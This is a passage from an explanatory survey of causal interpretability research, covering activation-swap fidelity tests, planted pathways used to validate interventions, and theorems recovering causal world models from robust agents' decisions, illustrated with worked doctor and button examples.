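According to Grant and colleagues, an unnatural state is harmless to many claims about a network if whatever is unusual about it doesn't affect the later layers. It is more worrying if the state activates a pathway the network never uses on real inputs, because the network may then produce the expected output for the wrong reason.

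Discarding the strangest states doesn't reliably solve this. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions used them. On one of their two tasks, successful interventions that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than those that didn't. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units being outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one test where the intervention couldn't use the directions that normally carry the answer. These interventions were designed to produce a particular answer, so the percentages don't apply to random swaps in a digit classifier.

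Asiaee recommends reporting fidelity for several intervention strengths, both weak and strong. Readers can then decide whether the 0.990 at p = 0.1 or the 0.689 at p = 0.5 matters for their purpose. The lower figure should matter to someone who plans to edit the network's activations heavily, though someone who wants to understand how it handles ordinary images might discount it. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because no value of p marks the point at which states become unnatural. Even at p = 0.1, about 26 units change together in a combination that may never occur. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory behind these tests doesn't specify which interventions to use.

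### A certified score and the right structure

Asiaee states that the method certifies a score for a chosen measure and a chosen distribution of swaps. It doesn't establish that the surrogate has captured the causal structure of interest, and more tests won't change that.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently flexible translation between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can match any neural network to any algorithm.

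The digit surrogates avoid this problem because their translation is fixed, with each retained unit corresponding to the same unit in the original. However, the retained units have no names, and Asiaee doesn't try to find out what any of them represents. A surrogate with 256 such units can have a certified fidelity of 0.95 and still be almost as hard to interpret as the original.

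## Causal models recovered from an agent's decisions

Swapping activations between runs, as Asiaee did, requires access to the network's internals. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked how much an observer could learn from a black box's choices alone. They proved that if an agent keeps choosing well after a wide enough range of changes to its environment, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of the environment, rather than of the agent itself.

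An agent here is anything that makes a choice to achieve a goal. A classifier counts because it chooses a label to keep error low.

### The decision problem

Richens and Everitt describe the environment with a causal Bayesian network. Like an SCM, it has arrows from causes to effects, but each variable has a table of probabilities given its direct causes instead of an equation and a noise term. They add a decision, D, and a utility, U, a number for how good the outcome is. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing D from what it observes. The policy's regret is how much less expected utility it gets than the best possible policy.

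The interventions are "local", meaning they change a variable without reference to the others, for example by setting it to a constant, adding a fixed amount or turning yes into no. A mixture picks one of several interventions at random, with stated probabilities. The observer tells the agent which mixture applies, and the agent responds with a policy, without retraining.

The theorem needs these assumptions:

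- The decision doesn't influence any variable that goes on to affect the utility. Taking an umbrella, for instance, doesn't change the weather.
- No single policy is best in every environment, since otherwise the agent could ignore the changes.
- The observer knows the utility function and the full list of variables, including every common cause. The agent itself needn't observe them all.

In almost all such problems, the optimal policies under every mixture of local interventions determine the whole graph upstream of the utility and all its probabilities. The exceptions require a coincidence, such as X changing only how much Y varies when the utility depends only on Y's average. In that case, X can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

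The causal hierarchy theorem implies that observational data almost never determine the effects of all interventions. Richens and Everitt found a set of questions whose answers do determine these effects, even though the observer sees only how the agent's decision responds.

### Reading a probability off a switch

In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to give a painkiller to patients who may have either of two diseases, X and Y, which nobody can observe directly. The table gives invented values for the painkiller's benefit minus its cost. Withholding it always scores 0.

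| | Y absent | Y present |
|---|---|---|
| X absent | −2 | 3 |
| X present | 1 | 5 |

An observer can find out how common Y is when nobody has X:

1. Tell the doctor that an intervention has removed X from everyone, do(X = 0). The doctor withholds the painkiller.
2. Use the table to find an intervention for which giving it is better. One is do(X = 0, Y = 1), where the benefit is 3.
3. Mix the two, with probability q for the intervention in step 1 and 1 − q for the one in step 2. Raise q from 0 to 1 and note where the doctor switches from giving the painkiller to withholding it. Suppose this happens at 0.75.
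4. At the switch, both choices are equally good. If B is the average benefit under do(X = 0) and p is the share of patients who then have Y, then

```
0.75 × B + 0.25 × 3 = 0       so  B = −1
3p − 2(1 − p) = −1            so  p = 0.2
```

The observer then repeats this for do(X = 1), mixing it with an intervention that removes both diseases. If the doctor now switches at 0.4, the same algebra gives B = 3 and p = 0.5. Setting X to present raises the probability of Y from 20% to 50%, so X causes Y. Two more switching points show whether Y causes X. If X has a probability of 30% whichever way Y is set, Y doesn't cause X. In that case, 30% × 50%, or 15%, of patients have both diseases when nobody intervenes.

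With more variables, the proof starts at the direct causes of the utility and works back through their causes. The observer holds the other variables fixed so that each new switching point depends on only one unknown probability.

### Regret and error

Real agents aren't optimal, and one that tolerates some regret may switch too early or too late. Let δ be the largest regret the agent allows, q̃ the observed switching point and Δ the advantage of the better choice in step 2, which is 3 in the example. The true switching point then lies between

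```
q̃ / (1 + δ/Δ)     and     q̃ / (1 − δ/Δ)
```

If the doctor switches at 0.75 with a regret of up to 0.3, the true switching point is between 0.68 and 0.83, and the probability of Y without X is between 12% and 28%. With X, where Δ is 2, the probability is between 31% and 69%. These ranges don't overlap, so the observer can still be sure that X causes Y. With a regret of up to 0.5, the ranges widen to 7–33% and 19–81% and overlap, so the procedure leaves out the arrow from X to Y.

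Richens and Everitt prove that when an agent's regret is small, the error in the probabilities recovered from its decisions grows in proportion to that regret. The recovered graph contains no false arrows but may lack weak ones. They also prove a converse, that an agent with a slightly wrong causal model can choose policies whose regret grows in proportion to the model's error.

*proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the result for imperfect agents relies on three further assumptions that the paper doesn't state:

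- **The agent doesn't randomise.** This matters, because a doctor who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time at random loses only 0.3 on average even when the right choice is worth 3. Such a doctor could stay within the limit without ever showing a clean switch.
- **Regret is low for every observation, not just on average.** Otherwise a doctor could be badly wrong about a symptom that only 1% of patients have.
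- **The imperfect agent's switching points are shifted versions of the optimal ones.** With only two choices, this one seems unnecessary. Richens and Everitt estimate the switching point by drawing q at random and counting how often the agent makes each choice. In the example, a doctor with a regret of up to 0.3 must choose correctly whenever q is below 0.675 or above 0.825, so the count gives a number in that range even if the doctor wavers inside it.

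Richens and Everitt tried a simplified version of the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a decision between two options and two hidden yes/no variables, one of which caused the other. When the regret limit was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two options, the procedure found the right causal direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The errors seemed to grow more slowly than the regret.

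This experiment mainly checks the algebra. The simulated agent computed the best decision from the true model and chose at random whenever both options were within the limit. Because the agent wasn't trained, the experiment doesn't show whether any trained system is robust enough for the procedure to work.

### Whose causal model it is

*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, an earlier post in the same LessWrong series, objects to the term "world model" in the paper's title. The post argues that the term implies the agent contains a representation of the world and consults it, whereas the theorem concerns only behaviour. The objection seems right, because a doctor who had memorised a long list of switching points without knowing what the diseases were would give the same answers and produce the same graph.

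The observer also chooses the variables. The same person's decisions could yield one graph over sodium intake and blood pressure and another over diet and life expectancy, and it would be odd to call both the person's internal model. The post suggests describing the result as the causal beliefs implied by the agent's behaviour, given the observer's variables. It compares this with a well-known theorem that derives a utility function from a person's consistent choices between bets without showing that the person calculates utilities.

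Whether these beliefs are true depends on the regret. If the doctor wrongly thinks that X has no effect on Y and chooses accordingly, the observer will recover a graph without the arrow from X to Y, and the doctor's answers may not reveal the error. The observer can treat the graph as a fact about the world only if they know from another source that the doctor's decisions are good.

Someone who wants to explain the agent may prefer the mistaken graph, because it describes how the doctor decides. Combined with the utility function, it predicts the doctor's choices under further interventions, as a surrogate should. But this works only if the doctor is consistent, and a tester would have to check the predictions against new answers from the doctor.

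### What the agent has to withstand

The theorem requires low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every variable upstream of the utility. Hardly any real system has shown this. The orbit transformer, for instance, predicted planetary motion accurately, but only in systems without interventions, so its failure to use Newton's law doesn't contradict the theorem. Richens and Everitt expect that part of the causal graph can be recovered from an agent that has low regret under fewer interventions, but they don't prove it.

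The number of questions also grows quickly with the number of variables. For n yes/no variables, the straightforward procedure finds up to n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ switching points, one for each variable under each setting of the others. That is 4 for two variables, 5,120 for ten and over ten million for twenty. Locating one switching point to within 0.01 takes about seven questions if the agent is optimal and the observer halves the range each time. Drawing q at random, as in the paper, takes nearly 2,000 questions for a standard error of 0.01.

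Most of the classifiers in earlier sections can't be tested this way, because their input is a record, not a description of what has changed. The LessWrong summary calls it unnatural for an agent to receive the intervention directly, since real agents have to infer changes through their senses. A co-author agreed in a reply, but pointed out that handling an unannounced change is strictly harder. An agent that can do so could also handle an announced change by ignoring the announcement, so the theorem still applies to it. A language model can read a description of an intervention, and the summary suggests questioning one this way about health.

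The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment holds for classification but not for most control problems, such as driving. Richens and Everitt expected they could drop it, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version without it. Their examples include a factory robot that moves around and transforms products. They also identified conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

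### Agents that pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) varied the agent's goal instead of its environment. The environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and reach. In each state the agent picks an action, and fixed probabilities determine the next state. The observer wants to recover those probabilities.

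A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. For every goal of depth at most n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability.

The proof again uses a switch in the agent's choice. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with unknown probability P. The observer offers the agent two goals that each involve pressing the button ten times. One requires the door to open at most r times, and the other requires more than r openings. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. If P is 30%, a perfect agent prefers "more than r" when r is 2 and "at most r" when r is 3. The observer can infer from this switch that P is between about 26% and 35%, and more presses would narrow the range.

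For an imperfect agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

```
√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

The table shows this limit for P = 30%, in percentage points.

| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 31 | 68 |
| 100 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible reveals a lot about its environment if its goals span enough steps. But Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even rough probabilities from an agent that optimizes only for the next step, because it can choose perfectly without knowing them.

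They also tested trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. Even so, the recovered model's average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is better evidence than the 2024 simulation because the agents had learned from experience, though the environment was tiny.

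The 2025 result recovers less than the earlier one. Suppose each state consists of two variables, X and Y, and X affects Y within the same time step. An agent can plan perfectly using only the probability of each next combination of values, and those probabilities usually don't show whether X affects Y or Y affects X. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

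They are also more explicit about what the recovered model represents. Their theorem shows that the policy encodes the environment's probabilities, not that the agent plans with them. If the observer instead assumes that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. The procedure can miss knowledge that an agent has but uses badly, which examining its activations directly might find.

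The proof assumes that the agent observes the whole state, and Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent must learn about variables it cannot observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses that case.
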